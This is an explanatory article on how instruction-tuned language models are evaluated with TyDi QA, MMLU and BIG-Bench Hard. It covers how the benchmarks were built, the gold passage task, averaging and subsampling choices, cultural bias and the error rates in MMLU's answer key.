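# Evaluating instruction-tuned models on TyDi QA, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

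## What is being compared, and with which tests

MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and TyDi QA are three public benchmarks for language models. Each is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a program can grade a model's replies without a human judge. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. BBH contains 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier language models scored poorly. TyDi QA contains questions in languages with very different structures, such as Bengali, Finnish and Korean. Researchers who train models to follow instructions often report the three scores together.

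Evaluators usually want to know whether a change in the training data or method made the model better. The answer can depend on which ability they test, so a single test can give the wrong idea of the data. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had made public, raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 but lowered its TyDi QA score from 43.2 to 30.5.

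*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical current comparison. It proposes a method for picking the most useful 0.5% of a pool of about 270,000 training examples, or around 1,350. The researchers train Llama-2-7B on the chosen examples, on 1,350 random ones and on the whole pool, and the MMLU scores are 47.9, 45.0 and 51.6 respectively. The first two runs use the same model and the same amount of data, so the 2.9-point difference between them should come from the selection. Whether it does depends on how the researchers built the prompts, marked the answers and chose among training runs, and on how much such scores vary by chance.

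### Terms

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained only to continue text. Given "What is the capital of Kenya?", it may well answer, but it may also continue with another quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, such as "Summarise this paragraph in one sentence" and a good summary. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but the loss counts only the tokens of the response. Wang and colleagues calculate this loss by summing −log p(token | everything before it) over those tokens.

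A few-shot prompt gives the model some solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question it has to answer. The number of demonstrations is the shot count, so a 0-shot prompt contains only the question. A 1-shot prompt for a multiple-choice test might begin "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. Answer: B" and then give a new question that stops at "Answer:". The demonstrations do not change the model's weights. They mainly show what form the answer should take, which matters a good deal for a base model and less for an instruction-tuned one.

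Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. For example, a model might be asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 35 minutes. A model that answers directly writes "10:15". With chain of thought, it first writes that the train has traveled for 20 minutes by 10:00 and has 15 minutes left, then answers "10:15". Researchers can prompt for this by including written reasoning in the demonstrations.

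Exact match gives 1 point if the answer extracted from the model's output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "12 March 1998" and the model answers "March 1998", exact match is 0. Both of the model's words are correct (precision 1) and they cover two of the three reference words (recall 2/3), so token F1 is 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. A macro-average is the mean of the subject, task or language scores, with each counted equally regardless of its number of questions. A model that gets 80% on a subject with 100 questions and 60% on one with 1,000 has a macro-average of 70%, although it answered 62% of all the questions correctly.

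Finally, researchers report their results on the test set. The validation set holds separate questions that they may use during development, for instance to choose which saved version of a model to keep. If they used the test set to choose, part of the winning version's score would come from luck on those particular questions, and the reported number would be too high.

### Where the set of three comes from

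In 2023 several groups released open instruction-tuned models and advertised them as comparable to ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, objected that most of the supporting experiments covered few tasks and relied on another model, usually GPT-4, to choose the better of two responses. Their own data gave them reason to doubt such judgments, since GPT-4's preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a response. They therefore assembled a broader suite of tests and used it to compare models trained on 12 instruction datasets and on mixtures of them. They named the LLaMA models trained on a mixture of seven of these datasets Tülu.

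The suite assigned one or two tests to each ability. MMLU tested factual knowledge, partly because its multiple-choice format lets researchers measure what a model knows without judging free text. BBH tested general reasoning, alongside GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. TyDi QA tested multilinguality, HumanEval tested programming, and further tests covered safety and open-ended requests. Little of this was new. Earlier work on instruction data had already used MMLU and BBH together, and Wang and colleagues say they followed prior evaluations closely. They claim to be the first to combine these elements for a systematic comparison.

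The labels were assigned without a study of what the questions demand. An MMLU question in elementary mathematics needs some calculation as well as recall. A model can also lose points on TyDi QA for copying too much of a passage that it interpreted correctly.

The reduction to three benchmarks came with work on selecting training data. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) wanted to pick from a large pool the examples that would help with one particular ability, given only a handful of questions that illustrate it. They used the evaluation set-up of the Tülu study and four of its datasets, but made MMLU, TyDi QA and BBH their main tests. They say they chose these three because each divides into subtasks with a few solved examples, which can serve as the illustrative questions, and because together the benchmarks cover different types of answer. The first reason probably also explains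 why programming was dropped. HumanEval has no such examples, so when Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) included it in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, they had to use a split that sets aside 16 of the benchmark's 164 problems as examples.

TyDi QA, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard came to be used together because they suited a particular kind of experiment. No one had shown that together they measure what makes an instruction-tuned model good, and they don't test programming, safety, conversation or long free-form answers.

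The table gives the usual settings. The last column shows how many questions the LESS study lists for its own test sets.

| Benchmark | Ability claimed | Answer type | Usual shot count | Metric | Test questions | Listed by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual knowledge | Letter of one of four options | 5 | Accuracy, macro-averaged over 57 subjects | 14,042 | 18,721 |
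| BBH | Reasoning | Chain of thought, then a short answer | 3 | Exact match, averaged over tasks | 6,511 | 920 |
| TyDi QA (gold passage) | Multilinguality | Span of text from a given passage | 1 | Token F1, macro-averaged over languages | 5,077 | 1,713 |

In the "gold passage" version of TyDi QA, the prompt includes the paragraph that contains the answer. This version covers nine of the benchmark's 11 languages, and papers quote both language counts.

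The full question counts for BBH and TyDi QA come from Nayak and colleagues. The smaller counts in the last column suggest subsamples, since 920 questions over 23 tasks is exactly 40 per task (own calculation). The LESS study follows the evaluation of Wang and colleagues, who say they cut down some benchmarks to save time on chain of thought. Two papers can therefore both report BBH results when one used seven times as many questions as the other.

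The MMLU figure of 18,721 is harder to explain, because the commonly used test file has 14,042 questions. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) lists a third number, 56,168, which is exactly four times 14,042, so the paper seems to count each answer option as a separate instance.

### Who still uses them

The three benchmarks are still used together mainly in papers on data selection. Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) use exactly these three, along with the LESS pool for two of their three base models. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same three as target abilities in its case study of which training examples different methods pick.

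One attraction of these benchmarks is that many results on them are already published, so a new method can be compared with older ones without repeating their training runs. The full-pool scores that Zhao and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B match those in the LESS study to the decimal on all three benchmarks, which suggests that they reused the numbers. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) state in *LESSER* that their baseline results come from Nayak and colleagues, except on one benchmark, for which they reran every method. Reusing results saves a lot of computing, but it makes the comparison depend on the earlier paper's prompts, marking rules and question counts. A small departure from any of these can be mistaken for an effect of the new method.

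Other groups have kept part of the set, and critics single out MMLU as worn out. Nayak and colleagues left it out of their main experiments as "largely saturated", meaning that it no longer shows clear trends when the training data change. Their main model, Llama-2-7B, still gets only about half of MMLU right after tuning. In its place they used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with 12,032 questions, alongside BBH, TyDi QA, GSM8K and HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues use the same five benchmarks. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), whose first author also worked on the Tülu study, still reported MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA in a suite of seven.

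Papers tend to leave out TyDi QA with less comment. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) includes MMLU and BBH among about ten benchmarks, all in English. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* also uses MMLU and BBH but not TyDi QA, and its only tests in other languages are two Chinese exams. The omission matters because training on mostly English data can damage a model's performance in other languages, as the ShareGPT result suggests, and English-only benchmarks can't measure that damage.

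BBH is dropped less often. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) keeps MMLU and TyDi QA but replaces BBH with SamSum, a dataset of dialogues to summarise. It also scores every test by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the reference text (lower is better), so its MMLU results cannot be compared with MMLU accuracies, even if the questions are the same. Some researchers use none of the three benchmarks. In *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, for example, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use GSM8K and three newer or harder tests of science and reasoning.

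Papers that use the same benchmark and metric may still use different settings. For MMLU, *Rethinking Data Selection* uses five demonstrations, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* uses four, and Han and Huang use none. Wang and colleagues ran the test with none (0-shot) and with five, and put the 0-shot scores in their main results. Their untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 31.5 without demonstrations and 33.8 with five. This 2.3-point difference is about four-fifths of the 2.9-point difference between careful and random selection in the example at the start.

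## TyDi QA: what it tests and which version to run

The name "TyDi QA" covers several tasks, so two papers that report it may have given their models quite different ones. In the original tasks, the model receives a whole Wikipedia article and may have to reply that it contains no answer, while in the gold passage task it receives one paragraph that always contains the answer. Instruction-tuning papers nearly always use the gold passage task, which is much easier, so readers who know only the original tasks will overestimate what the scores show.

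### Building the dataset

Clark, Choi and colleagues at Google Research introduced the benchmark in *TyDi QA* (2020). "TyDi" is short for "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ widely in structure. The 11 languages are Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Russian, Telugu and Thai. A typical Finnish noun has about 140 forms, Kiswahili marks the plural at the front of a word, and Thai rarely puts spaces between words. The researchers expected a model that handles all 11 to handle many other languages too. The full dataset has about 204,000 question-answer pairs.

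Annotators first saw the opening 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in their language and wrote a question that came to mind. The question could be only loosely related to the text, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Annotators had to want to know the answer, and the 100 characters could not contain it. The researchers checked 100 prompt-question pairs and found none in which the prompt answered the question.

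They then ran each question through a Google search restricted to Wikipedia in that language and kept the top article, minus its tables, long lists and info boxes. The article might not contain the answer.

In the last step, annotators read the article and picked the paragraph that answers the question, or indicated that there was none. Within that paragraph they marked the minimal answer, which is the shortest text that still answers the question satisfactorily, ideally one to three words. For a yes-or-no question they chose yes or no instead. One annotator labelled each training question, and three labelled each development and test question. Every annotator had to score at least 90% on a practice task, which they repeated during the project to keep their standards consistent.

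### Unseen answers and no translation

For older reading tests such as SQuAD, a large English dataset, annotators wrote questions about a paragraph in front of them. They tended to reuse the paragraph's words, so a program can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that most resembles the question. Writers who haven't seen the answer can't copy its wording, and their questions are also vaguer, as real questions often are. For example, someone who asks what sugar is made from may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant.

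Translators also tend to keep the word order of the original and write more formally than usual, which makes a translated test closer to English than what native speakers would write. This can raise the scores of models trained mostly on English. Translated questions also keep the topics of the English originals. One Bengali question in TyDi QA is about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English dataset would probably never mention.

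Later evidence supports this choice. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmark scores with votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot replies. In Chinese, scores on CMMLU, an exam benchmark written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU.

Clark and colleagues tested their own reasoning by counting the words that a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, ignoring the 100 most common words. They compared TyDi QA with two datasets whose question writers had seen the answers. XQuAD translates SQuAD questions and paragraphs into ten languages. MLQA has new English questions in the style of SQuAD, with translations into six languages. These are the average numbers of shared words:

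| Dataset | English | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (gold passage) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | not covered |
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

The English column isolates the effect of seeing the answer, because no translation is involved. XQuAD's English questions share four times as many words with the text around the answer as TyDi QA's do. Comparisons between languages are less informative, because grammar also lowers the count of shared words. In one Russian example, the question and the answering sentence both name Uranus and Earth, but with different case endings, so a program that compares words letter by letter finds no match.

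### The original tasks

The benchmark has two primary tasks. In passage selection, the model chooses the paragraph of an article that answers the question, or returns "null" if none does. In the minimal answer task, it receives the article and returns yes, no, null, or the start and end of the shortest span that fully answers the question. Null is often correct, because Wikipedia has much less text in some languages than others. Annotators found a minimal answer for 69% of the Arabic questions but only 22% of the Korean and Kiswahili questions.

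The three annotators sometimes disagree about whether an answer exists, so the majority decides. Without this rule, a model could get credit for returning null whenever a single annotator had missed the answer.

The evaluation program scores a minimal answer by how much its byte positions in the article overlap with those an annotator marked (a basic Latin letter takes one byte, and letters in many other scripts take two or three). Suppose an annotator marked "13 July 1318", which occupies 12 bytes, and the model returns only the "1318" at the end. All four of the model's bytes are correct (precision 1), and they cover a third of the marked answer (recall 1/3), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5. If the model returns the same year from another sentence, it gets 0. The program compares the model's span with each annotator's and keeps the highest score. It averages the scores within each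 language, then takes the mean over the ten languages other than English. English is in the dataset only to help developers find faults in their systems.

### The gold passage task

Clark and colleagues added the gold passage task so that researchers could run TyDi QA with programs written for SQuAD. It differs from the minimal answer task in almost every respect:

| | Minimal answer task | Gold passage task |
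|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | Whole article | One paragraph |
| Possible answers | Span of text, yes, no or null | Span of text |
| Unanswerable questions | Kept | Removed |
| Languages | 11 | 9 (no Japanese or Thai) |
| Score | F1 over byte positions | Exact match and token F1, as for SQuAD |
| Official average | 10 languages, without English | 8 languages, without English |

In the gold passage version of TyDi QA, a model doesn't have to search a long text, answer yes or no, or recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that invents an answer whenever it can't find one therefore loses no points for it. This version also leaves out Japanese and Thai because some SQuAD tools need spaces between words, so it doesn't test how models handle writing without them.

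Instruction-tuning researchers took this version, with one demonstration, from the Tülu study by Wang and colleagues. Later papers often describe it confusingly. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* mentions 11 languages and a provided passage, a combination that neither version has. Xia and colleagues list nine languages in their main text and 11 in an appendix. In the guide that accompanies the data, Google Research's *TyDi QA* (2020), the developers ask researchers to avoid such confusion by calling the gold passage task "TyDiQA-GoldP", never just "TyDi QA".

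The same guide leaves English out of the gold passage average. Xia and colleagues appear to include it, since there are only eight other languages. Including English can raise the average for a model trained mostly on English, as results for multilingual BERT (mBERT) show. mBERT is an early model that marks the start and end of an answer instead of writing text. When Clark and colleagues trained it on the gold passage questions in all nine languages, it averaged 79.0 without English and 78.7 with it (own calculation). When they trained it on the English SQuAD questions instead, it averaged 56.4 without English and 58.3 with it (own calculation). Most instruction data is in English, so a nine-language average may hide some of the damage that tuning does to other languages.

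### The closed-book variant

Wang and colleagues also ran a closed-book variant, which omits the passage to test whether the model can recall the answer. GPT-4 scored 70.8 with the passage and 27.6 without it, and LLaMA 65B scored 56.8 and 18.1.

Tuning can affect the two scores differently. Training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the Tülu mixture left its gold passage score almost unchanged at 56.6 but lowered its closed-book score from 18.1 to 13.3. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on a mixture of human-written data raised its gold passage score from 43.2 to 47.0 but lowered its closed-book score from 11.5 to 8.8. Reporting only the gold passage score would make this second result look like a gain in multilingual ability.

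Even a correct answer loses points if it is long, so the closed-book drop does not prove that the models forgot facts. The Wikipedia articles date from early 2019, so a model with newer information may also lose points, for example on a question about a city's population.

### Label errors and human scores

Trained linguists checked a sample of 200 question-answer pairs in Finnish and Russian. They judged 93% of the minimal answers correct, 92% of the chosen paragraphs and 85% of the null labels. Every wrong null label was a case where the annotator had missed an answer in the article. The gold passage task avoids this error because it has no null questions. Some wrong answers remain, often where a text contains several plausible dates. For example, two annotators correctly chose 1997 as the year the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title, but one chose 2001, which stood out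 in a long list of years. The check covered only two of the languages, so label quality could be better or worse in the others.

Clark and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring one annotator's answer against the other annotators' answers. The average was 79.9 for passage selection, 70.1 for minimal answers and 90.9 for the gold passage task. After training on each task, mBERT scored 63.1, 50.5 and 79.0. The researchers call their estimate pessimistic because two annotators can give different correct answers. A model could exceed it without reading better than a person. Training on thousands of annotated answers teaches a model where annotators usually start and end an answer, so it may match them more closely than they match each other.

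### How few questions some languages have

Clark and colleagues kept the test set of the primary tasks hidden for a public leaderboard, and the gold passage download contains only a training file and a development file. Researchers therefore use the development file as their test set. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, distributes a copy that calls this file "validation" and lists 5,077 questions in it. The table combines the counts with the F1 scores of mBERT after gold passage training and the human estimates:

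| Language | Questions | mBERT | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 921 | 81.7 | 85.8 |
| Russian | 812 | 76.2 | 96.3 |
| Finnish | 782 | 79.4 | 87.0 |
| Telugu | 669 | 83.3 | 97.1 |
| Indonesian | 565 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Kiswahili | 499 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 440 | 76.8 | 84.2 |
| Korean | 276 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| Bengali | 113 | 75.4 | 94.8 |

Bengali has about 2% of the questions but makes up a ninth of the macro-average over nine languages. Ten more correct answers in Bengali raise that average by a full point, while ten more in Arabic raise it by only 0.1 points (own calculations). Chance also affects the Bengali score most, so the average can move noticeably by chance alone.

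Xia and colleagues list 1,713 test questions, which matches a cap of 200 per language, with all 113 questions in Bengali and 200 in each of the other eight languages (own calculation). An evaluator who wants to match their results should apply the same cap. Anyone using the TensorFlow copy should check that it is version 3.0.0, which corrects misaligned answer positions that affected about a quarter of the examples.

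Clark and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages, because the questions, the annotators and the available Wikipedia text all differ. In the table, mBERT scores 14 points higher in Telugu than in Korean, but the human estimate is also 15 points higher in Telugu. mBERT scores higher in Bengali than in Korean, yet it falls 19 points short of the human estimate in Bengali and only 13 short in Korean. On passage selection, a program that always picks the first paragraph scores 64.7 in Arabic and 19.9 in Korean. Evaluators can compare two models on the same Korean questions, but a model's scores in Korean and Telugu do not show which language it handles better.

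### What a high score shows

A model with a high gold passage score can find a short answer in a given paragraph and copy it, in up to nine languages. It can do this without being able to write a correct sentence in Bengali or knowing anything about Bangladesh. For example, mBERT, which can't hold a conversation in any language, scored 79.0.

At least for a weak model, the test requires some grasp of the languages as well as knowing how to pick out an answer. mBERT fine-tuned only on English SQuAD questions scored 73.4 in English and 56.4 on average in the other languages. Training on TyDi QA itself added 3 points in English and 23 in the others.

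With larger models, a gain may come mainly from learning the task. Xia and colleagues compared the training examples that different methods selected for one Bengali question. Two simpler methods chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English example in which the answer comes from a given text. Across the whole benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 56.2 after training on the LESS selection, compared with 52.7 and 46.8 for the simpler methods. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* describes a similar case, where a method based on text similarity picked translation exercises for TyDi QA. These are single examples, but they suggest that training on the right task in English can help more than training on an unrelated task in the target language.

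Xia and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on only the nine TyDi QA validation examples, one per language. Its score rose from 46.4 to 52.8, about as much as with 13,000 random instruction examples. Nine examples can't teach a model nine languages, so it probably learned what kind of answer to give. The effect isn't dependable, since the same training lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 2 points and Mistral-7B's by 4.

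The GPT-4 result supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 scored 70.8, well below mBERT's 79.0, although it was far more capable. Token F1 penalises every extra word, and mBERT had learned how short the answers should be from nearly 50,000 gold passage questions, while GPT-4 had one demonstration.

Benchmarks of this type are also a poor guide to which model people prefer. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* reports correlations of 0.11 to 0.30 between XQuAD scores and Chatbot Arena votes in the four languages tested, though it gives no figure for TyDi QA. The correlations for ARC, a set of science questions, are above 0.7. The low figures for XQuAD are not surprising, because chatbot users rarely ask for a short extract from a paragraph.

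### Recent scores and newer tests

The latest TyDi QA scores come from research on data selection. Zhao and colleagues report 70.7 for Llama-3-8B after training on their full pool, 68.7 with the 0.5% they selected and 67.1 with a random 0.5%. The full-pool score almost equals GPT-4's from 2023, but Llama-3-8B learned how to answer from thousands of training examples, so the similar scores do not mean that it understands the languages as well as GPT-4.

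Developers of the leading models now tend to report scores on other multilingual tests, such as MGSM (school mathematics), MMMLU (a multilingual MMLU) and INCLUDE (general knowledge). *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that scores on such tests correlate poorly with human preferences and largely follow a model's reasoning and knowledge in English. Models mostly reason in English even when they answer in another language. Replacing TyDi QA with one of these tests makes the evaluation harder but may not measure language ability any better.

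Other researchers have built on TyDi QA. XOR-TyDi QA, from the University of Washington, covers seven languages and addresses the many questions whose answers aren't written down in the asker's language. A system may have to find the answer in English Wikipedia. Mr. TYDI tests search in 11 languages, where a system ranks passages by relevance to a question.

The closest successor to the original minimal answer task is *TyDi QA-WANA*, by Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025). It has 28,197 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa: Armenian, Azerbaijani, Farsi, Hebrew, Tajik, Turkish and four kinds of Arabic. The researchers collected the data in nearly the same way, again without translation. Unlike the gold passage task, it includes whole articles, yes-or-no answers and unanswerable questions. The articles are longer than TyDi QA's, with averages from 36,000 to 131,000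 bytes, compared with 5,000 to 30,000. Questions in the Arabic dialects come with articles in Modern Standard Arabic, so the model has to match a question in one variety to text in another.

Riley and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their results show why an overall score is hard to interpret when many questions have no answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.7 overall in Armenian and 58.4 in Egyptian Arabic, but on the questions that have an answer it scored lower in Armenian (40.3) than in Egyptian Arabic (54.6). The Armenian total is higher because about 78% of the Armenian test questions have no answer (own calculation from the published scores). A program that always replied "no answer" would score about 78 in Armenian and beat both models. Riley and colleagues advise reporting the answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

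The new dataset also has few test questions in some languages, with 104 in Farsi and 88 in Tajik, fewer than TyDi QA has in Bengali. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 11.7 points in Farsi and trails it by 10.6 in Tajik, while the two models are within 1.4 points of each other in the other eight varieties. The development set shows the same pattern, so these gaps may not be due to chance alone, but the sets are too small to measure their size reliably.

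*MultiWikiQA* (2025) covers far more languages (over 300) and gives a margin of error with every score. The margins can be wide. An untuned Llama model scores 71.5 ± 3.7 in French and 54.0 ± 9.0 in Friulian, a minority language of north-eastern Italy.

To compare a tuned model with published results, evaluators still have to run the gold passage task with one demonstration and the same questions as the earlier paper. They should publish the score for each language so that readers can calculate the average with or without English. To support a claim about what a model knows, they should add the closed-book variant. If the model is meant to answer questions about long documents, they need the minimal answer task or TyDi QA-WANA, because the gold passage task doesn't test whether the model will report that an answer is missing.

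## MMLU: what it tests and how far its answer key can be trusted

Unlike the gold passage task of TyDi QA, which provides a passage containing the answer, MMLU gives the model only a question and four options, so the model has to supply the knowledge itself. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure what a language model learns in pretraining, so they gave it at most a few solved examples and no training on the subjects.

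### Subjects, sources and splits

Of the 57 subjects, 19 belong to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 13 to the humanities and 12 to the social sciences. The other 13 are mostly medicine and business. Some fields appear at several levels, such as elementary, high school and college mathematics. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and questions for readers of Oxford University Press textbooks.

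One high school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" Options A to D are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Anyone who simply subtracts 25 from 100 would choose A.

Hendrycks and colleagues report 15,908 questions in three sets. The development set has five questions per subject (285 in all), used as demonstrations in few-shot prompts. The validation set has 1,540 questions for choosing settings, and the test set has 14,079, with at least 100 per subject. The three sets add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total.

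The test file that researchers use is slightly smaller, with 14,042 questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of every subject, and the sizes add up to that total. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) counts 589,764 questions in 42 languages, which is 14,042 per language. The LESS paper's figure of 18,721 test questions cannot be a count of distinct MMLU questions, because it is more than Hendrycks and colleagues collected for all three sets together.

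The original paper gives two human reference scores. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, against 25% for guessing. The expert score of about 89.8% is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. The researchers used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams where they could (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made educated guesses elsewhere. The same test-takers would probably score somewhat lower on MMLU itself, because it contains copying errors that the real exams don't.

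### Averaging over questions or over subjects

The subjects differ greatly in size, with 1,534 test questions in professional law and 100 in abstract algebra. An evaluator can average over all 14,042 questions or average the subject scores (the macro-average). The table shows how much a 10-point gain in one subject adds to each average (own calculations).

| 10-point gain in | Questions | Added to the average over questions | Added to the average over subjects |
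|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 1.09 points | 0.18 points |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.07 points | 0.18 points |

Instruction-tuning papers usually report the macro-average, but the original paper seems to average over questions. It reports an overall score of 43.9 for GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020. Averaging GPT-3's scores in the four groups gives 43.8 if questions are weighted equally and 43.3 if subjects are (own calculation). This half-point difference is much smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and a current model, but it is about a sixth of the 2.9-point gain from data selection in the example at the start. Two papers' scores are comparable only if both papers averaged in the same way.

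The choice matters less for ranking very different models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 open models to questions in 56 of the subjects. Scores in a typical pair of subjects had a correlation of 0.92 across models, so a model that does well in one usually does well in the other. However, the models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and such a wide range pushes correlations up. Among tuned versions of one base model, scores in different subjects may be less closely correlated.

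### What the score mixes

Papers usually present MMLU as a test of knowledge, and some questions need only recall, such as which embryonic structures the hyoid bone develops from. Others also need calculation. One econometrics question is to find the mean of y when yₜ = 0.2 + 0.4yₜ₋₁ + uₜ and u has a mean of zero. The answer is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.33. Many history questions come with a long extract from a speech or a law, so they also test reading.

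A model can do well on some MMLU subjects and badly on others. GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics. It could state the order of operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A model's overall score could therefore rise because it got better at arithmetic, without it learning any new facts.

The score also depends on skill at multiple choice. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. On this simple assumption, the two Llama-2-7B models in the opening example, which scored 47.9 and 45.0, would have known 30.5% and 26.7% of the answers (own calculation). Real models also gain points by ruling out implausible options.

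Training on other question-answering datasets also helps a model score well on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on several such datasets. It scored 48.9 and beat GPT-3, which had 16 times as many parameters. Those datasets taught it to answer questions and may also have taught it some facts. However, the researchers found that the unfamiliar format of the moral scenarios subject lowered UnifiedQA's score substantially. Each question in that subject describes two actions and asks which are clearly wrong, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong".

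A change of format can even reverse the order of two models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models called Metis-1.6, compares base models on MMLU in two formats. With five demonstrations and lettered options, one model scores 76.7 and another 71.9. In cloze format, where the evaluator usually hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, the same two models score 48.0 and 49.2. The first model's lead of almost five points with lettered options therefore can't be due to knowledge alone. The cloze score isn't a purer measure of knowledge, though, because many questions make no sense without their options.

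### The American slant

Parts of MMLU may be harder for someone who has never lived in the United States. The professional law and accounting questions assume US rules, usually without mentioning it, and the moral scenarios questions specify US moral standards.

Singh and colleagues measured how common this is. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The majority said yes for 28% of the questions. Of those tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The paper sometimes describes the whole 28% as Western knowledge, but this slightly overstates the result because a minority of these questions concern other parts of the world.

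The 28% applies to the macro-average, because every subject contributed 50 questions. Among all 14,042 questions, the share is roughly 36% (own calculation from the shares in six groups of subjects). It is higher because the largest subjects are in the humanities, where the share is 68%. In STEM it is about 3%.

Translated questions keep their American topics, so a Korean translation of MMLU partly tests how much a model knows about America. Translation also adds mistakes. Singh and colleagues started from machine translations to build Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages. The professionals who checked the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions edited 38.5% of the questions they were given. Sixteen of the 42 languages still rely on machine translation.

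The researchers recommend separate scores for culturally sensitive questions and for the rest, because models rank differently on the two. They compared the rankings of 14 models on each subset with the rankings on the full sample. On average across languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference would arise even if culture had no effect. The non-sensitive questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them will necessarily be closer to the full ranking. The sensitive subset is also smaller and has many more humanities questions. Separate scores are still worth having, but these rank changes don't show how much of the difference is due to culture.

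### Errors in the answer key

MMLU's virology answer key wrongly gives sending the army to West Africa as the way for the US to prevent Ebola outbreaks. To find out how common such errors are, 14 experts working with Gema and colleagues checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's, and then made their own judgment. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, contains 5,700 questions with labels for any faults found.

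The experts checked, in a fixed order, whether the question is clear, whether the options are clear, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether that option matches the answer key. These checks give five types of error. The shares in the table are estimates for the whole test set, adjusted for the size of each subject.

| Error | Share of all questions | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|---|
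| Unclear question | 2.47% | The question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | Copying split one option into two |
| No correct option | 0.62% | Someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | Two options mean the same, but the key accepts only one |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | The source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C |
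| Total | 6.49% | |

If each subject counts equally, as in the macro-average, the overall error rate is 5.93% (my calculation). Gema and colleagues also write that more than 9% of the examples are faulty. That figure doesn't match their table and probably comes from an earlier version with only 30 subjects.

Virology is by far the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, of which 33 have the wrong answer in the key. But it is a small subject, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the faulty questions in MMLU. Professional law has an error rate of 18% and accounts for almost a third of them (own calculations). In 11 of the 18 faulty law questions, the experts found more than one correct answer. Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no errors in the sample.

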